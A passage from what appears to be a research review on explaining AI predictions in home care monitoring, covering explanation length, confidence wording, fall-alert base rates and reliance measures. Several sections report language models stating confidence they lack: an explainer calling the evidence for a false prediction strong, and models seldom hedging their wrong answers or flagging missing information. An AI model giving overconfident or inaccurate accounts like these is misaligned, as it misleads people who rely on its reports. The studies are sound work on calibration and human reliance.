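| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With the short explanation, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did. This difference disappeared with the medium explanation but returned with the long one. Kizilcec concludes that designers should avoid both too little transparency and too much.

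That may be right, but the long explanation differed from the medium one in kind as well as in length. It showed disappointed learners the very grades they were unhappy about, and Kizilcec acknowledges that this may have turned their attention back to the result. The medium explanation was hardly plain, either, since it mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". It may have worked because it assured people that the process was fair. (Learners did report understanding the system better with the medium explanation than with the long one.)

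The study measured trust, and more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. For home monitoring, the more useful result is that the amount of detail affected only people who had been surprised. "No medicine taken" would surprise the daughter, so she would probably read the reasons closely. A false "taking medicine" would match what she expects on an ordinary morning, so she would have little reason to study the explanation, even though it could reveal the mistake.

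### When detail hides a mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured what people did with the extra detail. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some saw only the formula's estimate, while others also saw the formula itself, which added $350,000 for every bathroom, for example. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, but everyone saw the same estimates, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

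In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula became better at predicting its output. They did not follow its estimates more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, although following the formula would have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments.

Then they reached an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it did not adjust for this unusual combination. People who could see the formula, including its $350,000 per bathroom, corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

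A second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same result. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula did no detectable harm. In the fourth, seeing the formula was harmful again, but it made no detectable difference for people who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

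The researchers think so much detail kept people from noticing what was strange about the apartment. A later analysis of the first two experiments fits this explanation. Among people who had a model to help them, those who saw the whole eight-feature formula, the most information anyone received, estimated prices least accurately.

A formula is much harder to read than a sentence about a drawer, so the effect may be weaker in a home alert, but the risk is similar. If the daughter receives all six inputs from the mother's morning with their scores, she could easily overlook the front door, third on the list. Putting "Unusually, the front door opened at 7:58" at the top would point out the unusual input, as the warning about the bathrooms did.

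Longer text can also make readers more confident in answers without making them better at telling which ones are likely to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports this effect for language models' explanations of their answers.

Lukassen and colleagues found something similar for household electricity forecasts, although their readers were language models, which had to judge how far off each forecast was. Given only the forecast and its inputs, the models were right 36% of the time and rated their confidence at 3.3 out of 5. When they also had attributions, error statistics and a written narrative, they were right 39% of the time, which is not a reliable improvement, but their confidence rose to 3.9. Most of that rise appeared before the narrative was added.

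Readers may not use contrary evidence even when the explanation includes it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the photographs and the specifications each indicated. Seeing this extra information made people follow the advice more often when the two sources agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but did not change their decisions when the sources conflicted.

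The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations. People therefore lost nothing by ignoring a conflict, but they were wrong to treat agreement as proof. In the mother's flat, a visitor probably does make "taking medicine" less reliable, so the front door deserves attention. Mishra and colleagues recommend telling people what a disagreement means for the system's reliability. The daughter's explanation could read "The front door opened at 7:58, so a visitor may have opened the drawer", which is more likely to make her think than just the time the door opened.

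### Useful and annoying

A study set in the smart home suggests that length is only part of what makes an explanation hard to live with. Peña-Cáceres and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems*, adapted GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to explain what an automated home was doing. They then described five situations to 118 people, who rated the explanations on eight scales. These are four of the results:

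| Scale | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful or unusable | 66.4% | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Clear or confusing | 62.2% | 17.8% | 19.9% |
| Easy or complicated | 50.7% | 24.1% | 25.3% |
| Pleasant or annoying | 39.8% | 22.0% | 38.2% |

People rated the explanations useful two-thirds of the time, but annoying well over a third of the time. A quarter of all ratings were "very annoying".

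None of the five explanations was longer than two sentences, so shortening them would probably not have helped much. The situations may have mattered more than the length. In one, the participant is on a video call when the house loudspeakers announce an order to restock the fridge. In another, they have just sat down to watch their favourite programme when the phone reports a clogged sprinkler. Some participants said that explanations over a loudspeaker could be uncomfortable in a real home.

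The study did not compare shorter and longer versions of the explanations, and nobody lived with the system. Colleagues of the researchers recruited the participants, of whom 94 were men and 49 were between 16 and 19 years old. Only about 4% reported little experience with technology. People who receive home care might react quite differently. The explanations also concerned the house's own actions, which may matter less to people than a message about their mother.

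For each event, the system chooses whether to explain now or later, how much attention to demand, and which of three parts to include: what happened, why, and what to do. For example, a heating fault on a winter evening gets all three parts immediately, while a false alarm from a bedroom window gets only a brief account of what happened, delivered later. This seems a sensible way to avoid trying the reader's patience, but the ratings came from questionnaires about imagined situations, so they could not test the timing.

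### A short answer with more behind it

Many designers would avoid the trade-off by showing a short explanation first and the rest on request. For the mother's morning, this could look as follows:

| Where | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Lock screen | "The medicine drawer opened at 8:02. The front door had opened at 7:58, so a visitor may have opened the drawer." |
| After one tap | "There was movement in the kitchen at the time, as on most mornings. No sensor can detect whether anyone took a tablet." |
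| After a second tap | All six inputs with their scores, for a carer or clinician who wants them |

The lock-screen text is only 60% complete. Mentioning the kitchen motion instead of the front door would raise that to 65% but leave the daughter worse informed.

Several papers suggest giving a short explanation with more detail on request, but there is little evidence for this approach. Kulesza and colleagues suggest it for the more abstract parts of an explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues advise hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them, but note that this still needs testing. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) and *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), which is about shopping advice, both propose a short explanation with expandable detail as future work.

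The limited evidence supports the short first layer better than it supports the layers behind it. In interviews for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users described working on autopilot when exhausted, and the researchers observed that people often read only the first sentence of a long text. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that warns people when a chatbot's reply is manipulative. One participant liked "going deeper" through its levels, but thought the same detail on every message would be "a lot". Engagement also fell when the information took more effort to reach.

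If many readers never tap through to the details, the lock screen has to show anything that could change the daughter's decision, including the main evidence against the prediction. Otherwise she may read "The medicine drawer opened at 8:02" and put the phone away without seeing the rest of what the system discloses.

### Contrast with the usual routine

The contrastive explanations that Miller found people expect can also be shorter, because they leave out whatever is the same every day. For the mother's morning, that removes the movement in the kitchen, the empty bed and the hour, which together account for 38% of the attribution. If the drawer also usually opens around eight, only the front door is unusual. A sentence about the front door alone would be 16% complete, but it might be the most useful one for someone who knows the routine. Condensing a day of home-camera footage into a few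 lines involves much the same choice about what is unusual enough to report.

Contrasting an event with the resident's routine only works if the system knows the routine and the routine is sound. A new resident has no routine on record yet. If the home help comes every Tuesday and always looks in the drawer, a visitor with an open drawer is the usual pattern for a Tuesday, so the contrast would no longer flag it.

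An unusual event may also have had no effect on the prediction. If the bathroom window opened that morning for the first time in weeks but had an attribution of zero, the software could still mention it, separately from the reasons, as something else that was different that day.

### Letting the reader ask

Some of the older people van Leersum interviewed wanted to be able to question the system. Conversation seems an attractive way to avoid the trade-off between completeness and comprehensibility, because users get only the details they ask for, in the order they want them.

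*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people and ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI system's prediction and could change their answer. The prediction was right for seven of the ten applications. One group saw only the prediction. A second had a dashboard where they could open five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Two groups reached the same explanations through a scripted conversation with buttons, and in one of these the script steered people towards the factors they had relied on themselves. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

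| Interface | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted conversation | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted conversation about their own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% |

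Every form of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong prediction. The GPT-4 assistant had the largest effect, significantly larger than the dashboard's. People accepted correct predictions more often with the scripted conversation than with the prediction alone, but overall accuracy did not differ reliably between any of the groups. Explanations also made the session longer, from an average of 22 minutes without them to 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the GPT-4 assistant.

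People rated the conversations slightly more coherent and useful than the dashboard, but the differences were too small to be reliable.

He and colleagues attribute the overreliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. They did not measure the illusion directly, but two of their results suggest it. People who felt they understood the system better also relied on it more when it was wrong, and people who used the GPT-4 assistant were the worst at naming the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, as measured by SHAP values.

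The dashboard result is also a problem for layered explanations, because a dashboard mostly provides detail on request. The dashboard halved how often people stuck to a correct answer. Steering people back to their own reasons, a plausible remedy, made no significant difference.

Current language models would answer the questions better than GPT-4 did. But the most fluent interface in this study produced the most overreliance, so better prose alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

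Unlike the loan participants, the daughter can find out what happened. A conversation with the system could help her do that if it answered only from what the sensor log records. If she asks whether anyone else has been in the flat, the system can tell her that the front door opened at 7:58. If she asks whether her mother has taken her tablets, it should reply that no sensor can detect that and offer to ring her mother.

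## Saying how sure the system is

Suppose the classifier gives "taking medicine" a score of 0.95 on Monday and 0.41 on Tuesday, the highest score on both days. Because the label and the reasons are the same, the daughter reads the same sentence both mornings: "Your mother is taking her medicine, because the medicine drawer opened while she was in the kitchen." She can't tell that Tuesday's prediction was much less certain.

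A language model can make this worse because it describes weak evidence as fluently as strong evidence. LLMExplainer called the support for a false prediction strong, although it had no measure of the classifier's confidence on which to base that claim.

Language models don't reliably flag their own doubtful answers either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers. They also hedged 11.1% of their correct answers, and 36% of all hedged answers were correct. Asking models to state their confidence as a number may not help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models rated their confidence at 94% on average, however good the explanation was. It also describes a study in which models gave probabilities less often in severe situations, when the daughter would most want one.

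In a home system, then, the measure of doubt should come from the classifier. But the classifier's score needs some work first.

### When a score is a probability

If a K-nearest-neighbours classifier compares new data with five stored windows and four of them are labelled "taking medicine", the score for that label is 0.80. This score describes only those five windows, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the label is right 80% of the time. A neural network's scores look even more like probabilities because the calculation makes them add up to 1, but they are often too high.

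A score is calibrated if predictions with that score are correct that often. In symbols, for every score *s*,

P(prediction is correct | score = *s*) = *s*

Checking this requires someone to find out what really happened in a large number of cases. Here are 200 invented ones:

| Average score | Predictions | Correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 100 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.10 |

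This classifier is overconfident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average score − share correct|

Here *n* is the number of predictions in each row and *N* is the total. Each row holds half the predictions, so the error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.15. The simplest fix is to report 70% when the score is near 0.90 and 50% when it is near 0.60.

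Calibration done in one home may not work in another. The methods that Shi and colleagues tested were much less accurate in a home they had not been trained on, so confidence scores calibrated in the first home would probably have been far too high in the second.

To be useful, a detector's scores have to discriminate as well as be calibrated, which means they should be higher on days when someone falls. If people fall on one day in 500, a detector that reports a 0.2% chance of a fall every day is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless because it is the same whether or not someone falls.

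### A fall alert that is usually wrong

Now give the mother a wristband that detects falls. Suppose the manufacturer tested it on 100 people for 100 days, or 10,000 person-days, with these invented results:

| | Fall | No fall | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| No alert | 2 | 9,880 | 9,882 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the wristband detects 90% of falls and gives no alert on 99% of days without one. Yet only 18 of the 118 alerts are real, or about 15 in 100. Days without a fall outnumber days with one by about 500 to 1, so even a 1% error rate on them produces far more alerts than the falls do. Many people who saw the advertised figures would wrongly conclude that an alert almost certainly means a fall.

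The alert is informative because it raises the chance of a fall on any given day about 76-fold, from 1 in 500.

The figure also depends on who wears the wristband. For people who fall five times as often, the same device would catch 90 falls and raise about 99 false alarms, so nearly half of the alerts would be real. The original figure also comes from only 118 alerts. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 23 in 100, so a message that gave it as "15.3%" would overstate its precision.

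### Four ways to tell the daughter

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | "Fall detected (15% confidence)" | She has to guess what the 15% refers to |
| Frequency | "About 15 in 100 alerts like this are real falls" | It tells her nothing about today in particular |
| Word | "Possible fall" | People understand the word very differently |
| Reason for doubt | "The wristband registered a hard knock. Bumping a door frame can also cause this" | She can't tell how often this happens |

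**Percentages.** In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but they disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

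Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some saw an indicator of high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a change of wording. People rated high-confidence answers only slightly higher for accuracy than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5), even though the indicators differed so much.

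**Frequencies.** With a frequency, the daughter can at least see what is being counted. Psychologists call counts taken straight from experience, such as "18 of 118 alerts", natural frequencies. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people puzzles with the same structure as the wristband example. People reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the puzzle used percentages and 46% of the time when it used natural frequencies. The daughter would gain less than this suggests, because in a message with "15 in 100" the answer is already worked out. But if the manufacturer gives her only the 90% and the 99%, she has to work it out herself.

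The word "possible" is an especially bad choice because people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). They also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is more severe, and as a lower one when it is rare. A fall is both severe and rare, so it is hard to predict how the daughter would interpret the word.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put numbers on eleven expressions of probability and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people, whose answers clustered near zero and near fifty. So if a model picks a word to match a calibrated probability, people will tend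 to read it as a lower one. This is dangerous in a fall alert, because the reader may underestimate the chance that someone has fallen.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used simulated trivia answers, people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those beginning "I'm sure it's".

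**Reasons for doubt.** Unlike a number, a reason gives the daughter something to check, such as whether her mother bumped into anything. The best message probably combines a reason with a frequency and puts the instruction first: "Please ring your mother now. Her wristband registered a hard knock at 14:10. About 15 in 100 alerts like this are real falls. Bumping a door frame can also cause one." This is a judgement, because the evidence comes from chatbots, puzzles and word ratings, not from fall alerts.

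### What the model knows and what the reader believes

Sometimes a usable measure of doubt exists but doesn't reach the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of this information is lost. They had three language models answer multiple-choice or trivia questions and recorded the probability each model assigned internally to its answer. Then 301 people read the answers and the models' explanations, but not the probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

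With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' internal probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because people were too confident. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the internal probabilities. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

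A second experiment varied the explanations. Each began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer, and came in a long version, a short version or a version with no reasons. For one model, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People's confidence followed the wording closely, but it also rose with length. The extra words didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those with no reasons, with no reliable difference between them.

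Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal probability. They kept only the responses in which "I am not sure" went with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. However, no participants used a system that matched its wording live.

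Matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. People knew when to doubt the model but had no better answer of their own. The daughter is in a stronger position because she can phone to check.

The same rule would be easy to build into a home system. The software would select the wording based on the calibrated score instead of leaving it to the language model. Tuesday's message might then begin "The system is not sure, but your mother may be taking her medicine."

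### "I'm not sure, but"

The effect of a message may also depend on whose doubt it expresses. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

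| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |

(People in the "No AI" group never saw the AI's answers, so their agreement was a coincidence.)

Doubt expressed in the first person ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal doubt changed both in the same directions, but not significantly. Of the people who read first-person doubt, 21% attributed it to the AI's own limits, compared with 7% of those who read impersonal doubt, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. By the same logic, "The wristband can't tell whether this was a fall" might work better than "It is unclear whether your mother fell", though the study didn't test messages like these.

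The benefit depended heavily on how often the AI was wrong. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. Half of the answers were false, so any added caution was bound to help. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. On those rough figures, random hedging would do more harm than good if the AI were right more than about three-quarters of the time.

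*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed on exactly the AI's wrong answers. Acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. When the AI itself placed the hedges, 69% of them fell on wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers then fell less, and the drop was not significant, while acceptance of the correct answers it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. A home system therefore needs to be calibrated, so that its hedges fall on likely errors, before its designers work on the wording.

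*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) followed up Kim and colleagues' experiment, using 192 people, similar medical questions and many of the same measures. It replaced the hedges with numerical scores for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word, so it isn't a replication. None of these scores improved accuracy, which was 66% without them and between 62% and 65% with them. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made people check less often, and they opened a link for 32% of answers instead of 56%. The researchers suggest that the display let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. For the daughter, a detailed display of uncertainty wouldn't be worth having if it replaced the phone call.

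### A silent sensor

All of this assumes that the sensors are working. If the medicine drawer's sensor sends nothing all morning, the drawer may have stayed shut, or the battery may be flat. A feature vector that counts events contains a 0 either way.

A failed sensor can lead to a false alarm or a missed problem. A dead motion sensor makes an ordinary day look like a sharp drop in activity, which could trigger an alert, while a dead wristband produces no alerts, and the daughter would probably take that as good news.

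A calibrated probability doesn't cover this kind of doubt, because it came from cases in which the sensors worked. The system needs to treat missing data as missing. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MindBridge*, do this in a research tool that looks for signs of cognitive difficulty in the way people speak. It gives each feature of a person's speech a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more signs of difficulty, and combines them as a weighted average:

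index = Σ *w* × *s* / Σ *w*

Both sums include only the features for which there is evidence. Suppose one feature with weight 1 scores 60, another with weight ½ scores 40, and a third with weight 1 is missing because the recording was poor. Leaving out the third gives 80 / 1.5, or about 53. Counting it as zero would give 80 / 2.5, or 32, so the poor recording would make the person seem to have fewer difficulties.

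However, an index of 53 based on two features looks as reliable as one based on three, so the tool also reports which features were missing. In a small study, ten adults compared three versions of a report. Nine gave the top rank to the version that explained the evidence and its limits before giving the index. All ten said the version with only a number was the most likely to make people fixate and overreact. The index is not a probability of dementia, but readers could easily mistake a bare "53" for one.

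For the mother's drawer, the sensor could send a short signal every hour whether or not anything has happened. The software could then separate three cases:

| Hourly signal | Drawer events | Message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arriving | Yes | "The medicine drawer opened at 8:02." |
| Arriving | None | "The medicine drawer has not opened this morning." |
| Stopped at 22:00 | None | "The drawer sensor stopped working at 22:00, so the system can't tell whether the drawer has opened. Please ask the home help to check the battery." |

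The designer should have ordinary code check for the hourly signal and choose the third message, rather than rely on a language model to notice the gap. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out information needed to answer them. When models answered anyway, they mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 answers.

### When to warn anyway

Most of the wristband's alerts are false, but that is no reason to withhold them. Write *p* for the calibrated probability of a fall, *B* for the harm that prompt help prevents and *C* for the cost of a false alarm. An alert is worth sending if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

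*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If reaching someone quickly after a fall is worth 50 needless phone calls, an alert is justified when the chance of a real fall is above 1/51, or about 2%, so a 15% chance is more than enough. If the message is about a late vitamin tablet and the benefit is worth only two needless calls, the threshold rises to 33%, and a 15% chance is too low to justify sending it.

The formula assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, but in practice the tenth probably does more than the first. The wristband raises one false alarm per person every 100 days and a real alert only about once in a year and a half. At those rates, there is a 44% chance that the daughter's first five alerts will all be false. If they are, she may not interrupt a meeting to ring when the sixth arrives.

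One mistake can do lasting damage to trust. Among Warren and colleagues' participants who saw a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.42 points on a five-point scale when they learned that the chatbot's answer was wrong, and rose by only 0.45 when they learned that it was right. They were reacting to a single chatbot answer, and people may forgive a fall detector more readily because they understand why it errs on the side of caution. But the woman in van Leersum's interviews had her sensors taken out after one frightening text message.

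This loss of attention can make a more sensitive detector less safe. Suppose a new setting catches 19 of the 20 falls instead of 18 but raises 400 false alarms instead of 100. If the daughter responds to 90% of alerts under the old setting, help comes for about 16 of the 20 falls. If the extra false alarms lower her response rate to 60%, help comes for about 11. The new setting is better only if she responds to more than about 85% of alerts.

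Checking with the wearer first would help more than changing the threshold. The wristband could vibrate and give the mother a minute to cancel before it contacts anyone, like the watch that one of van Leersum's participants stopped in time. If wearers cancelled 80 of the 100 false alarms and none of the real ones, 18 of the remaining 38 alerts would be real. Some people who have fallen will cancel too, out of embarrassment or confusion. If two of the 18 did, 16 of 36 alerts would be real, but two people who needed help would have cancelled the call for it. The message to the daughter would also need a new figure, because "about 15 in 100" would be far too low.

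## How explanations are tested, and what the usual tests miss

Suppose the company that makes the mother's sensors has two versions of the daughter's messages and wants to know which is better. It could ask the daughter which she prefers, or measure which version leads to fewer missed tablets. Researchers have used both kinds of measure and several in between, and a version that does better on one can do worse on another.

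| Measure | How to apply it to the daughter | What a good result can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | Ask which message she likes better | She may like a message that misleads her |
| Self-rated understanding | Ask how well she understands the system | She may be mistaken |
| Tested understanding | Describe a morning and ask what the system would report | She may not use what she knows when a message arrives |
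| Reliance | Record which right and wrong predictions she accepts | Some mistakes do far more harm than others |
| Result of the action | Count missed doses and needless phone calls | Something other than the messages may have changed |

To test understanding, a researcher might ask a daughter what her phone will show if the home help opens the medicine drawer to look for a plaster. If she answers "taking medicine", she understands the system's main weakness, however she would rate her own understanding.

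The measures take more time and effort towards the bottom of the table, and the last one requires months and somebody to count tablets. The easier measures predict the harder ones only loosely. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment on apartment prices, people who saw a simple formula became better at predicting its output but did not make better use of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

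### What healthcare studies measure

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people used explanations from a working AI model. The studies most often measured understanding (33 studies), followed by trust (about 30), how well people did the task (23) and satisfaction (11).

Most of the evidence on understanding is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Seventeen studies only asked people to rate their own understanding, and just two tested it with a questionnaire.

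Only two studies covered reliance as Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define it: willingness to hand control to the machine. Ten others recorded whether people changed their decisions or agreed with the system after reading an explanation, but the review counts these under "explanation power", the capacity of the reasons to make someone accept a prediction. A false explanation can also have this power. The review's list of properties does not include patient outcomes.

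Unlike the daughter, the participants in 75 of the 82 studies had medical training. Only three studies looked at how people with a particular health condition responded to explanations. This is partly because the reviewers excluded 18 studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task. The samples were also small, averaging 34.5 people. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and this was acknowledged as a limitation in only six of those 21. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend that researchers who can find only a few people interview them thoroughly instead of calculating averages.

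### One hundred alerts

A study that records decisions can still miss what matters if it reduces them to one number. Suppose the daughter receives 100 alerts that her mother may have missed her tablets, and 80 are right. She follows an alert if she rings her mother and rejects it if she doesn't.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right alerts she follows (of 80) | 60 | 70 |
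| Wrong alerts she follows (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| All alerts she follows | 68 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 70 + 2 = 72 |

A researcher who measured only how often the user followed the alerts would report a large success, because the figure rose from 68 to 88, while counting only correct decisions would show no effect. Neither measure shows that the user now follows 90% of the wrong alerts, up from 40%.

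Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, provide a useful yardstick for such cases. If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, and a reader who cannot tell right from wrong follows a share *a* of its predictions, the share of correct decisions will on average be

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

Someone who followed 68 of the 100 alerts at random would make 60.8 correct decisions. The daughter made 72, so without explanations she was clearly picking up on something. Someone who followed 88 at random would make 72.8, and the daughter with explanations still made only 72. Her ability to tell good alerts from bad ones has gone, and the extra alerts she follows make up for the loss because most alerts are right. (If she followed all 100, she would make 80 correct decisions.)

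The explanations may not have harmed anyone. They led to ten more calls about tablets her mother had missed and ten more needless calls, which many daughters would consider worthwhile. But suppose the 100 messages had said "taking medicine", so that following one meant not calling. The same figures would then mean ten fewer needless calls and ten more missed doses that nobody noticed. The number of correct decisions is 72 in every case, so we can tell these situations apart only by looking at the results of the daughter's actions.

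Real experiments show a similar pattern. When Mishra and colleagues added written explanations to their advice on car prices, the overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at spotting wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to be reliable.

### Two ratios in place of one score

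The daughter may follow a right alert because it changed her mind or because she already thought the same. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them decide again. They calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = (starts wrong, gets right advice, switches to it) / (starts wrong, gets right advice)

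relative self-reliance = (starts right, gets wrong advice, keeps own answer) / (starts right, gets wrong advice)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reader would score 1 on each. They can't be calculated from the table of 100 alerts, because it doesn't record what the daughter thought before each one. Suppose she guesses before each alert whether her mother has missed her tablets. Her guess is wrong for 30 of the 80 correct alerts and right for 15 of the 20 incorrect ones, and she never changes a guess that the alert confirms.

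| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative AI reliance | 10/30 = 33% | 20/30 = 67% |
| Relative self-reliance | 12/15 = 80% | 2/15 = 13% |

The explanations make her much readier to accept a correction and much worse at sticking with her own answer when it is right. The loan experiment by He and colleagues found the same trade-off using the same two measures. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also found it. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-only explanations, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

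Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in a study of 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI advice was right for half of the reviews, and one group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, as calculated by LIME. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, which is not a reliable difference. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the difference in behaviour.

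The ratios leave out every case in which the person and the system agree from the start, on the grounds that nobody can tell whom the person relied on. This omission matters in home monitoring. If the system wrongly reports "taking medicine" and the daughter already expected that, both are wrong, but neither ratio counts the case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out the possible cases side by side, and an older, simpler approach does classify this one as overreliance. A home study should therefore report the share of all wrong predictions that people accept, as well as the two ratios.

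Asking people to decide before they see the advice can also be artificial. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions people form no judgement of their own before the advice arrives, and that they may stick to their first answer once they have given it. The daughter, for example, usually has no opinion about the medicine drawer until her phone buzzes.

Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Twenty used lay people or paid online workers, which is closer to the daughter's position than the medical studies were. But about half of the studies acknowledged that the tasks had little to do with the participants' own expertise or interests. Seven only simulated the AI system. Most took a fixed measurement of reliance and did not follow how it developed.

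### Well-rated explanations and five tasks

Lukassen and colleagues' study of household electricity forecasts is the most direct test of whether highly rated explanations lead to better judgements. The forecasts covered one house near Paris over 60 weeks. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each explained every forecast in at most six bullet points for a reader with no technical background. In an earlier study by the same group, explanations produced this way had scored 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

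The researchers then set five tasks and collected 2,730 judgements. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Task | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, repeated with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would move if three inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
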